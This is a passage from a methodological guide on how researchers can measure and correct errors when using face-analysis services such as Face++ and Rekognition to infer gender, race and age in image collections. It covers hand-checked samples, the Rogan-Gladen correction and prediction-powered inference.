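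Discarding low-confidence labels can also help with comparisons, if the discarded people resemble the rest of their group. Wrong labels mix the groups and make the differences between them look smaller. In the invented collection, before the threshold, 9.3% of the people labelled "Male" are women and 3.2% of those labelled "Female" are men, so a true gap of 100 followers between men and women would appear as about 87. After the threshold it would appear as 96. Chen and colleagues' result is the reason to be wary of assuming that the discarded people resemble the rest of their group.

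### Ways to keep the doubtful faces

The simplest alternative to discarding low-confidence labels is to use the scores as weights. A face labelled "Female" with a score of 60 counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. Suppose that in a collection of 100 faces, 40 are labelled "Female" with a score of 99, 10 "Female" with a score of 60, and 50 "Male" with a score of 98. Counting labels gives 50% women, and a threshold of 80 gives 44.4% (40 of 90). Weighting gives 46.6% (39.6 + 6 + 1 = 46.6 of 100). Weighting is correct on average if the scores are calibrated.

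If the scores don't match the labels' actual accuracy, the researcher can replace each score with the accuracy of its band in a hand-checked sample. In the first table above, labels with scores between 95 and 99 were right 90% of the time, so each would count as 0.9 of a person of the labelled gender. Without this step, an overconfident service's weights are close to 0 or 1, and weighting gives nearly the same result as counting labels.

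Weights also work for comparisons. To estimate the average outcome for a group, Chen and colleagues multiply each person's outcome by the probability that the person belongs to the group:

average for the group = sum of (probability × outcome) / sum of probabilities

In their lending example, weighting gives approval rates of 70% and 30%, which match the true rates exactly. Weighting fails when people with the same score have different outcomes depending on their actual group. In a second example, the disadvantaged group has a higher approval rate than its neighbours in each neighbourhood, and the true overall gap is 10 points. The threshold method puts the gap at 46 points and weighting puts it at about 18. In the mortgage data, weighting made the gaps between races too small. Reporting the results of both methods would at least show how much the choice matters, though the true value need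 not lie between them.

Separate thresholds for each group don't fix unequal coverage by themselves, because the researcher has only the labels and doesn't know who belongs to which group. In the invented collection, keeping the most confident 88% of "Female" labels and the most confident 88% of "Male" labels leaves the share labelled "Female" at 46.5%, the same as before. This is better than 44.6%, but it preserves the original error. To keep equal shares of actual women and men, the researcher has to learn from a checked sample how many of each the threshold removes. Separate thresholds for darker-skinned women would also need a measure of skin tone, which Rekognition doesn't return.

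The remaining option is to send the doubtful faces to people. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe how to route predictions below a chosen confidence, or a random percentage of predictions, to human reviewers. A researcher can do the same with a spreadsheet. In the invented collection, three annotators would make 3,600 judgements on the 1,200 doubtful faces, compared with 30,000 for the whole collection. If their majority answer is right 98% of the time for both women and men, combining their labels with the service's labels for the other faces gives an estimate of 49.1% women and an accuracy of 98.1%, without discarding any faces. As in any hand check, the annotators shouldn't see the service's label first.

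Reviewing only the low-confidence faces misses the confident mistakes, 168 of them here, and does not show how many there are. Reviewing a random percentage of faces is better for finding them. Review also helps less with race than with gender, because annotators often disagree on the same faces that are difficult for a classifier, such as those of Latino and Middle Eastern people.

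## Why age is often left out

Services estimate age much less accurately than gender. Researchers also can't filter out doubtful estimates with a confidence threshold, because an age comes with a range or a margin instead of a score. Several studies that used Face++ report gender and race but no age. Messias and colleagues could have reported ages, since Chakraborty and colleagues did so for the same Twitter users. Neither Messias and colleagues nor Lima and colleagues, who studied Gab, explain why they left age out. No researchers seem to have stated explicitly in a published study that they dropped age because the labels were poor, though the accuracy figures would have justified doing so.

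### Accuracy by age group

In 2018, Jung and colleagues tested the services' age estimates on the celebrity headshots, the IMDb-Wiki photographs and 94 Twitter pictures on which three workers had agreed about age. They used seven age groups: 13–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64, and 65 or over. The table shows how often each service chose the right group.

| Service | Celebrities | IMDb-Wiki | Twitter | All pictures |
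|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 28% | 34% | 41% | 34% |
| IBM | 53% | 37% | 36% | 37% |
| Amazon | 35% | 30% | 36% | 30% |
| Microsoft | 37% | 45% | 66% | 45% |

IMDb-Wiki supplies 99% of the pictures, so it determines the values in the last column. Clear photographs did little to help with estimating age. Face++ gave the right gender for all 100 celebrities but the right age group for only 28.

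The team also measured errors in years, subtracting the true age from the estimated age. For services that return an age range, it averaged the errors at the bottom and the top of the range separately.

| Service | Celebrities | IMDb-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | −15.2 to −1.6 | −8.9 to +6.4 |
| IBM | −8.9 to −1.3 | −5.5 to +1.6 |
| Amazon | −10.9 to +6.9 | −2.1 to +16.6 |
| Microsoft | −5.2 | +2.7 |

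According to the paper's text, Face++ underestimated celebrities' ages by 15.2 years on average, but that figure is for the bottom of its estimated age range. The middle of the range was about eight years too low.

These averages don't show how large a typical error was, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. An average close to Microsoft's +2.7 could come from judging one person 15 years too old and another 10 years too young. The direction of the error also depends on the pictures. On average, Microsoft judged the celebrities five years too young and the people in IMDb-Wiki nearly three years too old, so a researcher who compared two such collections could find an age difference of about eight years where none existed.

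### What grouping does to the score

Sorting ages into groups accounts for part of the poor scores. With the groups above, a 33-year-old estimated at 36 is put in the wrong group, although the estimate is only three years off, while a 25-year-old estimated at 34 is put in the right group with an error of nine years.

An estimate that is three years too high moves a person out of a ten-year group only if that person is in the group's last three years, which is true of about three people in ten. If ages are spread evenly within each group and no error is larger than the group is wide, then

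share in the wrong group = average size of the error / width of the group

An average error of four years therefore puts 40% of people in the wrong ten-year group, but only 20% in the wrong twenty-year group. If some errors are larger than the width of the group, the formula overstates the share of people in the wrong group. Most of the 2018 groups are ten years wide, so Microsoft's score of 45% is roughly what you would expect from a service with an average error of five or six years.

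Chakraborty and colleagues used only four age groups: adolescent (13 to 19), young (20 to 39), mid-aged (40 to 64) and old (65 and over). On the 100 pictures they checked, Face++ chose the same group as the majority of three volunteers in 68% of cases. A program that labelled everybody "young" would probably have matched the volunteers almost as often, in about 61% of cases, since Face++ gave that label to 61% of all users.

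The team also reported a more lenient figure of 83%, for which it accepted either of two neighboring groups if Face++'s own error range crossed the border between them. With the average range of 6.5 years, an estimate between 20 and 26 could count as "adolescent" or "young", and one between 34 and 39 as "young" or "mid-aged". Among the estimates in the young group, only those from 27 to 33 had to match exactly.

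The errors matter for the paper's claim that mid-aged people are scarce on Twitter. Face++ put 9.3% of users in that group, compared with 33.2% of the US population. If it placed 40% of mid-aged users in a younger group and made no errors in the other direction, the true share would be about 15%. The claim would still hold, but the gap would be smaller.

### How old a person looks

People also find age hard to judge. Chakraborty and colleagues' volunteers agreed with a kappa of 0.58. If they used the four groups in about the same proportions as Face++, any two of them chose the same group for about 78% of the pictures. On the same assumption, Face++'s 68% corresponds to a kappa of 0.40, so it did worse than a person would have.

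Other studies report mixed results on how often people agree about age. Jung and colleagues' workers were unanimous about age far less often than about gender. Huang and colleagues' annotators agreed 80% of the time on age, the same as on race, and 98% of the time on gender. Face++ matched the annotators' majority label for age for 82.8% of the annotated users, its lowest score of the three attributes.

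The review *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017) describes the study with the most favourable result, in which at least two of three workers could identify an age range for 96.6% of 1,000 Twitter users. This standard is easy to meet when there are few possible answers, because with only two, at least two of the three workers always agree.

Annotators can judge only apparent age, or how old a person looks in the picture. The celebrity and IMDb-Wiki tests used actual age, while the Twitter tests with annotators used apparent age. Microsoft's higher score on the Twitter pictures fits the idea that services mainly learn apparent age, although those pictures were also easier because the annotators had all agreed on them.

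Several things can separate the two ages:

- **The date of the photograph.** A 41-year-old may still use a profile picture from the age of 33. An estimate of 33 is right for the picture and wrong for the user. Newspapers likewise reprint old portraits. The 2018 team avoided the problem by working out each person's age when the photograph was taken, but a profile picture rarely comes with a date.
- **Make-up, hair dye and cosmetic surgery.** Jung and colleagues suggested these as reasons for the poor results, without testing them.
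- **Editing.** A filter that smooths the skin probably lowers the estimate, but none of the tests described here measured its effect.

Apparent age is the right measure for studying whether a magazine shows older-looking women, and old photographs do no harm there. But both cause errors in a study of how old a platform's users are.

### Studies that kept age

An and Weber kept age in their study of New York Twitter users. They compared Face++'s estimates with ages stated in users' profiles, such as "25 years old". According to the 2017 review, a quarter of the estimates were within three years of the stated age and three quarters were within 11. The remaining quarter were far enough off to always fall in the wrong ten-year group. An and Weber thought the estimates were good enough for reasoning about age groups across a population, but not for determining an individual's exact age.

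Some researchers average the age estimates from several pictures of the same person. Zhong and colleagues did this for each user's profile pictures on different networks, then sorted users into three groups: 25 or under, 26 to 34, and 35 or over. *Fine-grained Mining of Illicit Drug Use Patterns Using Social Multimedia Data* (2016) averaged Microsoft's estimates over the selfies of each of 406 Instagram users, who had posted an average of 32 each. The study concluded that averaging could reduce the uncertainty to less than a year.

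That conclusion holds only for errors that vary from picture to picture. Let s be the typical size of the varying error, b an error that is the same in every picture of that person, and n the number of pictures. Then

typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

With s = 5 years, b = 0 and 32 pictures, the error is 0.9 years. If the service also underestimates the person's age by five years on average, the error is 5.1 years, and more pictures won't bring it below five.

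NIST, the US standards institute, bought some of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost daily since 2000. It plots an algorithm's age estimates for these pictures against his actual age, which separates two kinds of error. The scatter of the estimates around their trend shows the error that varies between pictures, and the distance between the trend and his actual age shows the constant error.

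Microsoft's service did well in another test on Twitter users. Kostakos, Pandya and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring demographic data of marginalized users in Twitter with computer vision APIs*, compared its age groups with labels people assigned by hand to two samples of 1,163 and 659 users. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.89 and 0.90, which the team rated as very good.

AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but it subtracts much less when one answer is far more common than the others. With the age mix that Face++ reported for Twitter, the 68% in Chakraborty and colleagues' check would give a kappa of 0.40 and an AC1 of 0.61. Comparing the AC1 of 0.89 directly with a kappa from another study would therefore overstate the difference. Still, 0.89 is much better than 0.61, and Microsoft also had the highest age accuracy on Twitter pictures in 2018. New users now have to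 ask Microsoft for access to the age label.

Wang and colleagues kept age in their BiasPainter tool. Ten students checked Face++'s age estimates for 54 portraits, and more than four of them rejected the estimate for only 3 portraits. But as with gender, the students saw Face++'s estimate before judging it, and an estimate that is ten years off can easily look acceptable.

### The LAION-5B audit

*Unmasking LAION-5B*, a recent study, reports age for a large collection. The team drew 1,004,277 image addresses from the collection, about half from its English part and half from its multilingual part, and could still download 464,161 of the images. After discarding faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, it had 79,902 left. FairFace assigned each face to one of nine age ranges, most of them ten years wide. DeepFace estimated age in whole years, which the team sorted into the same ranges.

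Both models placed far more people in the 20 to 39 age range than an even spread would produce. FairFace put more of them in their twenties and DeepFace more in their thirties. In both sets of results, women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people, but the shift came at age 30 with FairFace and 40 with DeepFace. The paper's margin of error, about half a percentage point, covers only random sampling error, and the choice of model changed the results by much more than that.

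To support the age labels, the team quotes 60% accuracy for FairFace and an average error of 4.65 years for DeepFace. By the formula above, an error of that size would put nearly half of people in the wrong ten-year range. The 60% also comes from FairFace's own test set. On the pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests, *FairFace* reports 54%, and accuracy depended heavily on age:

| Age | Right age range |
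|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 80% |
| 10 to 29 | 68% |
| 30 to 49 | 43% |
| 50 and over | 46% |

Accuracy varied much less by race, from 50% for Middle Eastern faces to 60% for East Asian ones. The training data mattered more. When the researchers trained a classifier of the same design on UTKFace, it chose the right age range for only 11% of people aged 30 to 49.

The two models' results for 20- to 39-year-olds differ only in how they divide that group, but the audit's finding about the group could still be wrong if both models tend to underestimate older people's ages. The team acknowledges that the models may share biases and leaves a check against human labels or self-reported ages to future work.

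Rondina and colleagues show how large such a bias can be. For one of the two commercial services they tested, their results for the 200 people in the control group give these totals:

| Age | People truly in the group | People the service put there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 19 | 40 | 35 |
| 20 to 39 | 49 | 80 |
| 40 to 59 | 58 | 56 |
| 60 and over | 53 | 29 |

The service placed 48% of people in the correct one of nine age ranges and 86% in either the correct range or one next to it, but its errors went mostly one way. Of the 111 people aged 40 or over, it put 69 in a range that was too young and 6 in one that was too old. As a result, it reported that 40% of the whole group were aged 20 to 39, when the true share was 24.5%. If FairFace and DeepFace have the same bias, which they may not, a collection with an ordinary mix of ages could produce the pattern in the audit.

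The same team found a different bias for people with Down syndrome. Both services assigned some adults with the condition to children's age ranges. In one set of results, 15 of the 51 people in their twenties were classified as 10 to 19.

### The NIST evaluations

Age estimation has improved considerably since the first of these studies. According to NIST, the best algorithm in 2014 came within five years of the true age for 67% of photographs, with an average error of 4.3 years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lowest average error on the same set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years by 2024. NIST keeps the test open and adds new algorithms to the results several times a year. The table shows the average error in years of each developer's latest algorithm for people aged 18 to 24, from the August 2025 update.

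| Developer | Police mugshots | Immigration office photos | Visa photos | Border webcams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Innovatrics | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Yoti | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Jumio | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| AIlu | 7.5 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 |

The accuracy of age estimates varies more between developers than it has improved over the past decade. An error of 2.0 to 2.6 years would put 20% to 26% of people in the wrong ten-year age group, and an error of 7.5 years might put well over half in the wrong group.

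In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* described falling errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups among the newest algorithms. But according to Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, the ranking still changes with age, demographic group and image resolution. A researcher therefore can't simply choose the algorithm that ranks highest overall.

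Users of Face++ or Rekognition can learn very little from these results. None of the algorithms in the August 2025 results came from Megvii, Amazon or Microsoft, and NIST notes that the ones it tests are prototypes that may not be on sale. The photographs are also unlike most web images. Even the border pictures, which often have poor lighting and turned heads, show a single traveller in front of an officer's webcam. The eyes in these pictures are 38 pixels apart on average, but they would be only about 20 pixels apart in the smallest faces that the LAION-5B audit accepted. NIST has begun to report errors by this distance (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*), which should help researchers choose a minimum face size.

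NIST's figures are most directly useful for removing children from a collection. A cautious researcher might discard every face with an estimated age below 25. On immigration office photographs, this rule would miss 2% of 17-year-olds with the best algorithm and 52% with the worst. Most algorithms would miss more girls than boys. The rule also discards many adults in their early twenties, so it distorts any count by age.

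### Broad groups and averages

The old reason for leaving age out still holds for narrow age groups. The best new algorithms are almost accurate enough to sort young adults into ten-year groups, but nobody has shown that the services most researchers use are as good. Researchers can ignore the problem only if they need just a rough impression of individual faces, for example to pick out pictures of clearly elderly people.

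Using broad age groups improves accuracy but doesn't necessarily improve the estimated number of people in each group. If Rondina and colleagues' control group is split at 40, the service puts 174 of the 200 people (87%) on the correct side. All 26 errors are people over 40 whom it placed below 40, so its estimate of the share under 40 is 57.5%, when the true share is 44.5%.

Average age has the same weakness. Using the midpoint of each age range, and 75 for the oldest range, gives an average age of 42 for the people in the control group, but 37 from the service's labels. The error comes entirely from people aged 40 or over, for whom the service's average is about nine years too low. For those under 40, the true and estimated averages are both about 21. This result comes from one service and 200 good photographs, but it suggests that average age estimates are more accurate for a collection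 of students than for one of politicians.

A trend in estimated age is more reliable than a single average if the photographs stay similar and the people's ages don't change much. If a service underestimates the ages in a newspaper's portraits by five years every year, the average will be wrong, but a two-year rise will still appear as a two-year rise. If the service underestimates old people's ages more than young people's, as it did in the control group, a larger rise will look smaller than it is.

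Researchers who keep age should save the estimate or range that the service returned, not just the age group. They can then move the borders between groups and see whether a finding depends on them. Borders also cause fewer errors when few people are close to them. In a collection of school and retirement photographs, a split at 40 would cause few errors, but a split at 18 would cause more because many of the students would be close to that age.

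## Checking a sample by hand and correcting the totals

A service's error rates vary so much between collections that researchers have to measure them on their own images. Checking a few hundred faces by hand is enough to do this, and researchers can then use the results to correct the totals.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should be a random selection of the images left in the collection after all the study's filters. If the study discards small faces and group photographs, the sample should leave them out too, because errors on those faces don't affect the totals.

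A plain random sample works badly when one category is rare. Suppose a service labels 9,000 faces "Male" and 1,000 "Female". A random sample of 600 would include only about 60 faces labelled "Female", so the researcher draws 300 faces from each label instead. Annotators find 6 women among the faces labelled "Male" and 60 men among those labelled "Female". Each checked "Male" face stands for 30 faces in the collection, and each checked "Female" face stands for three and a third.

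| Service's label | Men checked | Women checked | Men in the collection | Women in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 294 | 6 | 8,820 | 180 |
| Female | 60 | 240 | 200 | 800 |

A researcher who forgot to scale up the sample would conclude that the service labelled 240 of 246 women correctly, or 98%. The right figure is 800 of 980, or 82%.

The result depends heavily on the six women in the first row. Six women in 300 checked faces is 2%, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 4%, so the service could be labelling anywhere from 67% to 91% of the women correctly. Checking more of the "Male" faces would narrow that range.

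Oversampling is legitimate as long as the researcher knows every face's chance of selection and no face has a chance of zero. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this condition. In its example, a researcher draws 100 of 10,000 documents at random, so each document has a 1% chance of selection.

A study that compares groups, such as newspapers or decades, needs a separate confusion matrix for each group and enough hand-checked faces to estimate its error rates. Correcting the overall total doesn't require knowing the skin tone or age of every face. A random sample contains darker-skinned women and older men in about the same proportions as the full collection, so its average error rates reflect that mix.

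### Labelling the sample

At least three annotators should label every face, each working alone and without seeing the service's answer. They need written instructions, a "can't tell" option and a mark showing which face to judge when an image contains several. Annotators can only judge how a person looks, so a study of how people identify needs self-reports or public records instead.

Labelling about 50 faces first and computing kappa lets the team rewrite the instructions or merge two categories if agreement on race is poor. Pictures on which the annotators disagree should stay in the sample, because dropping them, as Jung and colleagues did in 2018, makes the service look more accurate than it is.

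The annotators' majority vote can also be wrong. If it is wrong for 3% of faces and the service is wrong for 5%, and the mistakes are unrelated, the two will differ on nearly 8% of faces, so the service will look worse than it is. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will differ less often and the service will look better.

One remedy is to have an expert settle some of the cases, or to look up the person pictured. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) shows how to do this without sending every case to the expert. Two annotators label the whole sample, and the expert reviews a random part of it, chosen so that each case has a known probability of review. That probability can be high where the annotators disagree, but it can't be zero where they agree, since two people can make the same mistake. The expert's answers are used to correct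 the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The method assumes that the expert is right, or at least that the expert's answer is what the researchers want to measure.

### How many faces to check

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the gender labels were right for 88 of 100 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. For race, the labels were right for 79 of 100, which gives an interval of about 70% to 86%.

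To plan a narrower interval, let a be the expected accuracy and d the margin of error on either side. The number of faces to check is then roughly

n = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / d²

| Margin of error | Faces needed at 88% accuracy | Faces needed at 79% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 163 | 255 |
| 3 points | 451 | 709 |
| 2 points | 1,015 | 1,594 |
| 1 point | 4,057 | 6,374 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many faces. Going from 100 faces to about 450 is usually practical, requiring 1,350 judgements in total from three annotators, but labelling enough faces for a margin of one percentage point seldom is.

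These numbers apply separately to each group whose accuracy the study reports. To estimate a service's accuracy on women to within three percentage points, a researcher needs about 450 women in the sample. In the Twitter collection, where Face++ labelled 13.7% of users Black, a random sample of 100 pictures would include about 14 such users. If Face++ were right about 12 of them, the interval would run from 60% to 96%.

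### Agreement mistaken for accuracy

Chakraborty and colleagues reported kappas of 1.0 for gender and 0.865 for race. These measure only how well their volunteers agreed with each other, not whether Face++ labelled the 100 pictures correctly.

Messias and colleagues quoted the kappas when they discussed Face++'s accuracy, writing that the earlier team had "evaluated the effectiveness of the inference made by Face++". A year later, Lima and colleagues repeated the point in nearly the same words in their study of Gab. Neither paper mentions the accuracy of 88% for gender or 79% for race. Those figures were not hard to find, since Fabrício Benevenuto worked on all three papers and Johnnatan Messias on the first two.

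A high kappa among annotators is still useful, because it means the reference labels are consistent enough to test a service against. A paper can keep readers from mistaking this agreement for the service's accuracy by naming both sides of each comparison, for example "the annotators agreed with one another on 96% of faces, and the service agreed with their majority answer on 88%".

### Correcting a share

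Knowing the error rates, a researcher can work backwards from the share a service reports to the true one. Two terms from medical testing help here. Sensitivity is the share of women whom the service labels "Female", and specificity is the share of men whom it labels "Male". If p is the true share of women, the earlier formula for the share labelled "Female" becomes

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

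Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed share = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented collection of 10,000 faces used earlier to test thresholds, the service labels 90% of women and 97% of men correctly, and it reports 46.5% women. The corrected share is

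(0.465 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.435 / 0.87 = 0.50

which is the true share. The numerator takes away the 3% of men counted as women, and the denominator makes up for the women counted as men. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

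The same correction shows how much the missing accuracy figures could matter on Gab, where Face++ labelled 67.2% of the users with a usable face as men. If it mislabelled 12% of each gender there, the true share of men would be 73%, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion. The share labelled Asian, 15.8%, might be much further off. If Face++ recognised 90% of Asian users but also labelled 10% of everyone else Asian, the true share would be about 7%. These error rates are guesses, since nobody checked Gab pictures by hand.

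### How certain the corrected share is

The corrected share has a wider margin of error than the uncorrected one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Let o be the observed share among N faces, s the sensitivity measured on W checked women, and c the specificity measured on M checked men. The variance of the corrected share is then

[o(1 − o)/N + p² × s(1 − s)/W + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/M] / (s + c − 1)²

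With 200 women and 200 men checked in the invented collection, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the result is 50% plus or minus 3 points. Treating the error rates as exact would leave only the term with N and give a margin of about 1 point, which is far too small. Using the 400 hand labels alone, without the service, would give a margin of 5 points.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how checking too few people without a condition can leave the corrected figure very uncertain. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The team took the test's error rates from another study, which had checked 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of that uncertainty comes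 from the 32 people without HIV. A researcher estimating a rare category of face likewise has to check many faces outside the category.

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way can also mislead. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. A bootstrap avoids that approximation. The program draws new samples, with replacement, from both the collection and the checked faces, recalculates the corrected share thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

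### Correcting within each label

The researcher can also correct the total by starting from the labels. Suppose the researcher checks 400 random faces from the invented collection. Of the 186 labelled "Female", 180 show women (96.8%), and of the 214 labelled "Male", 20 show women (9.3%). Applying these rates to all the labels gives an estimated share of women of 0.465 × 0.968 + 0.535 × 0.093 = 0.50.

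Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* that this within-label method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula whenever the checked sample is a random draw from the same collection. But it goes wrong if the researcher reuses the results of the hand check on a collection with a different share of women. Suppose women make up 30% of the following year's photographs and the service's error rates stay the same, so that it labels 29.1% of the faces "Female". The within-label method then estimates 34.8% women, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 30%. Checking more faces from the first year would not reduce the within-label method's error.

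Meertens and colleagues wrote for statistics offices, which often check a sample once and use it for months. A researcher who studies a magazine over decades must also choose between reusing one check and checking again. The safest design is to check some faces from every period and apply the within-label method to each period. If that is impractical, the Rogan-Gladen formula can apply the results of one check to several periods, but only while the photographs and the service's model remain similar from one period to the next.

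### Three or more categories

With three race categories, correcting the totals means solving three equations with three unknowns. Each row of this invented confusion matrix shows how a service labels people of one race.

| True category | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Black | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Asian | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Suppose the service reports 69.05% White, 15.2% Black and 15.75% Asian. With w, b and a for the true shares, the columns of the matrix give

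0.90w + 0.05b + 0.08a = 0.6905

0.02w + 0.90b + 0.02a = 0.1520

0.08w + 0.05b + 0.90a = 0.1575

The solution is 75% White, 15% Black and 10% Asian, so the service overstated the Asian share by more than half. Solving the equations is the same as inverting the matrix. In R, the command is `solve(t(M), s)`, where M holds the table and s holds the reported shares. For two categories, this gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows.

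The equations have no unique solution if the annotators use more categories than the service does. For example, if they record White, Black, Asian and Latino faces while the service returns only the first three, there are four unknown shares and three reported ones. The within-label method still works, because the researcher only has to find out what share of the faces given each label are Latino. Only this method can estimate the share of a group missing from the service's list, and it requires the checked sample to come from the collection itself.

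### When the correction fails

Correcting totals with error rates from another study can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. Face++ labelled 52.7% of the users in Messias and colleagues' study "Female". An and Weber found that it correctly labelled 82% of women and 86% of men on Twitter in New York, and those rates give a corrected share of 57%. The error rates from the 2017 test on parliamentarians, in which Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, give 67%. Both sets of rates describe the same service at about the same time, and nothing in Messias and colleagues' study shows which set fits its users better.

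Comparisons between collections are especially sensitive to the choice of error rates. In the earlier example, Face++ classified 33% of the people in an imaginary Senegalese newspaper as women and 47% in a Finnish one, although both showed equal numbers of women and men. Correcting with separate error rates for darker and lighter faces gives 50% for both. A researcher who instead applies the average rates for all the parliamentarians to both papers gets 42% and 60%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 18.

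Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake in a setting where one AI model marks the answers of two others. On a set of biology questions, he measured the marker's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to both. The corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each group, with an interval for the difference, before sharing any error rates. If the interval excludes zero, the groups need separate rates. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can share rates, because a small check can easily miss a real difference.

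The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives women and men the label "Female" equally often. At 0, the labels contain no information about gender and the correction is undefined. When the index is close to 0, the formula magnifies small errors. Suppose a classifier recognises 25% of Latino faces, as FairFace's did in 2019, and labels 9% of a collection Latino. The corrected share is 20% if its specificity is 95%, but 11% if its specificity is 93%. Few studies could measure specificity precisely enough to tell which figure is right.

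The formula sometimes returns an impossible number. If a service labels 2% of a group of company directors "Female" and the researcher assumes that it mislabels 3% of men (a specificity of 97%), the corrected share of women is −1%. Such a service would have labelled at least 3% of the group "Female", so either the assumed specificity is too low for these photographs or chance has distorted one of the numbers. Rounding the result up to zero would hide the problem.

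### Regressions and group comparisons

Random labelling errors shrink the differences between groups, so researchers often reason that any difference they do find must be real.

That reasoning fails once a study includes another variable. Suppose men have 200 followers and women 100, whatever they write about. There are as many sports accounts as fashion accounts, men run 80% of the sports accounts and 20% of the fashion accounts, and the service mislabels 10% of each gender at random. Among the accounts labelled "Male", 97% of the sports accounts but only 69% of the fashion accounts belong to men, so the sports accounts average 197 followers and the fashion accounts 169. The accounts labelled "Female" show the same gap of 28. After controlling for the labelled gender, the researcher would report that sports attracts more followers than fashion, although the subject makes no difference.

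TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found such effects in real data. They relabelled 448,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, using Perspective, a Google tool with an accuracy of 92%. Perspective was slightly more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if it mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. With Perspective's labels, toxic comments appeared to receive fewer likes, but the human ratings showed no such relationship. In another analysis, the errors hid a relationship that the human ratings did show.

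They also reviewed 48 studies that had classified texts by machine. Of these, 85% reported measures of accuracy such as precision or recall, but only one corrected for the errors. Reporting accuracy does not replace correction, and *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of statistics based on predicted data, likewise concludes that accurate predictions do not guarantee valid results.

Errors that differ between groups can create a false finding. Men made up 47% of Messias and colleagues' Twitter users but 57% of the most-followed 1%. Face++ could have produced that gap by itself if it had mislabelled 19% of the women in the most-followed group and none of the men. Its error rates for the parliamentarians were close to these. But the gap is probably real, because Face++ mislabelled only 6% of the women with lighter skin among the parliamentarians, and it labelled two thirds of the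 Twitter users white. Checking 300 of the most-followed users by hand would have settled the matter with much less effort than collecting the data.

### Combining hand labels with machine labels

Design-based supervised learning (Egami and colleagues) and prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) are related methods that use a small hand-checked sample to correct an analysis of the whole collection. Both keep the machine's label for every face and use the hand labels to estimate and remove the average error in the machine's labels. Neither requires the service to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated.

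In the simplest case, with a share, prediction-powered inference works as follows:

corrected share = machine's share in the whole collection − (machine's share in the sample − hand-labelled share in the sample)

Suppose a researcher checks 400 random faces from the invented collection and finds 200 women. The service labels 20 of the women "Male" and 6 of the men "Female", so it counts 186 women, or 46.5%. That is 3.5 points too low, and adding those points back gives a corrected share of 50%. The margin of error is 2.7 points. Hand labels alone would require about 1,360 faces to reach the same margin.

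Design-based supervised learning gives each face a corrected value that the researcher can put into an ordinary regression:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (hand label − prediction)

Here R is 1 for a checked face and 0 for any other, π is the face's chance of selection, and women count as 1 and men as 0. With 400 of 10,000 faces checked, π is 0.04, so each error the annotators find counts 25 times. A woman labelled "Male" gets a value of 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25, and a man labelled "Female" gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. All other faces keep the value of their label. These values make no sense for any single person, but their sum is 4,650 + 20 × 25 − 6 × 25 = 5,000, which is the right number of women. The full method replaces the label with a prediction that can also use the confidence score and other facts about the photograph.

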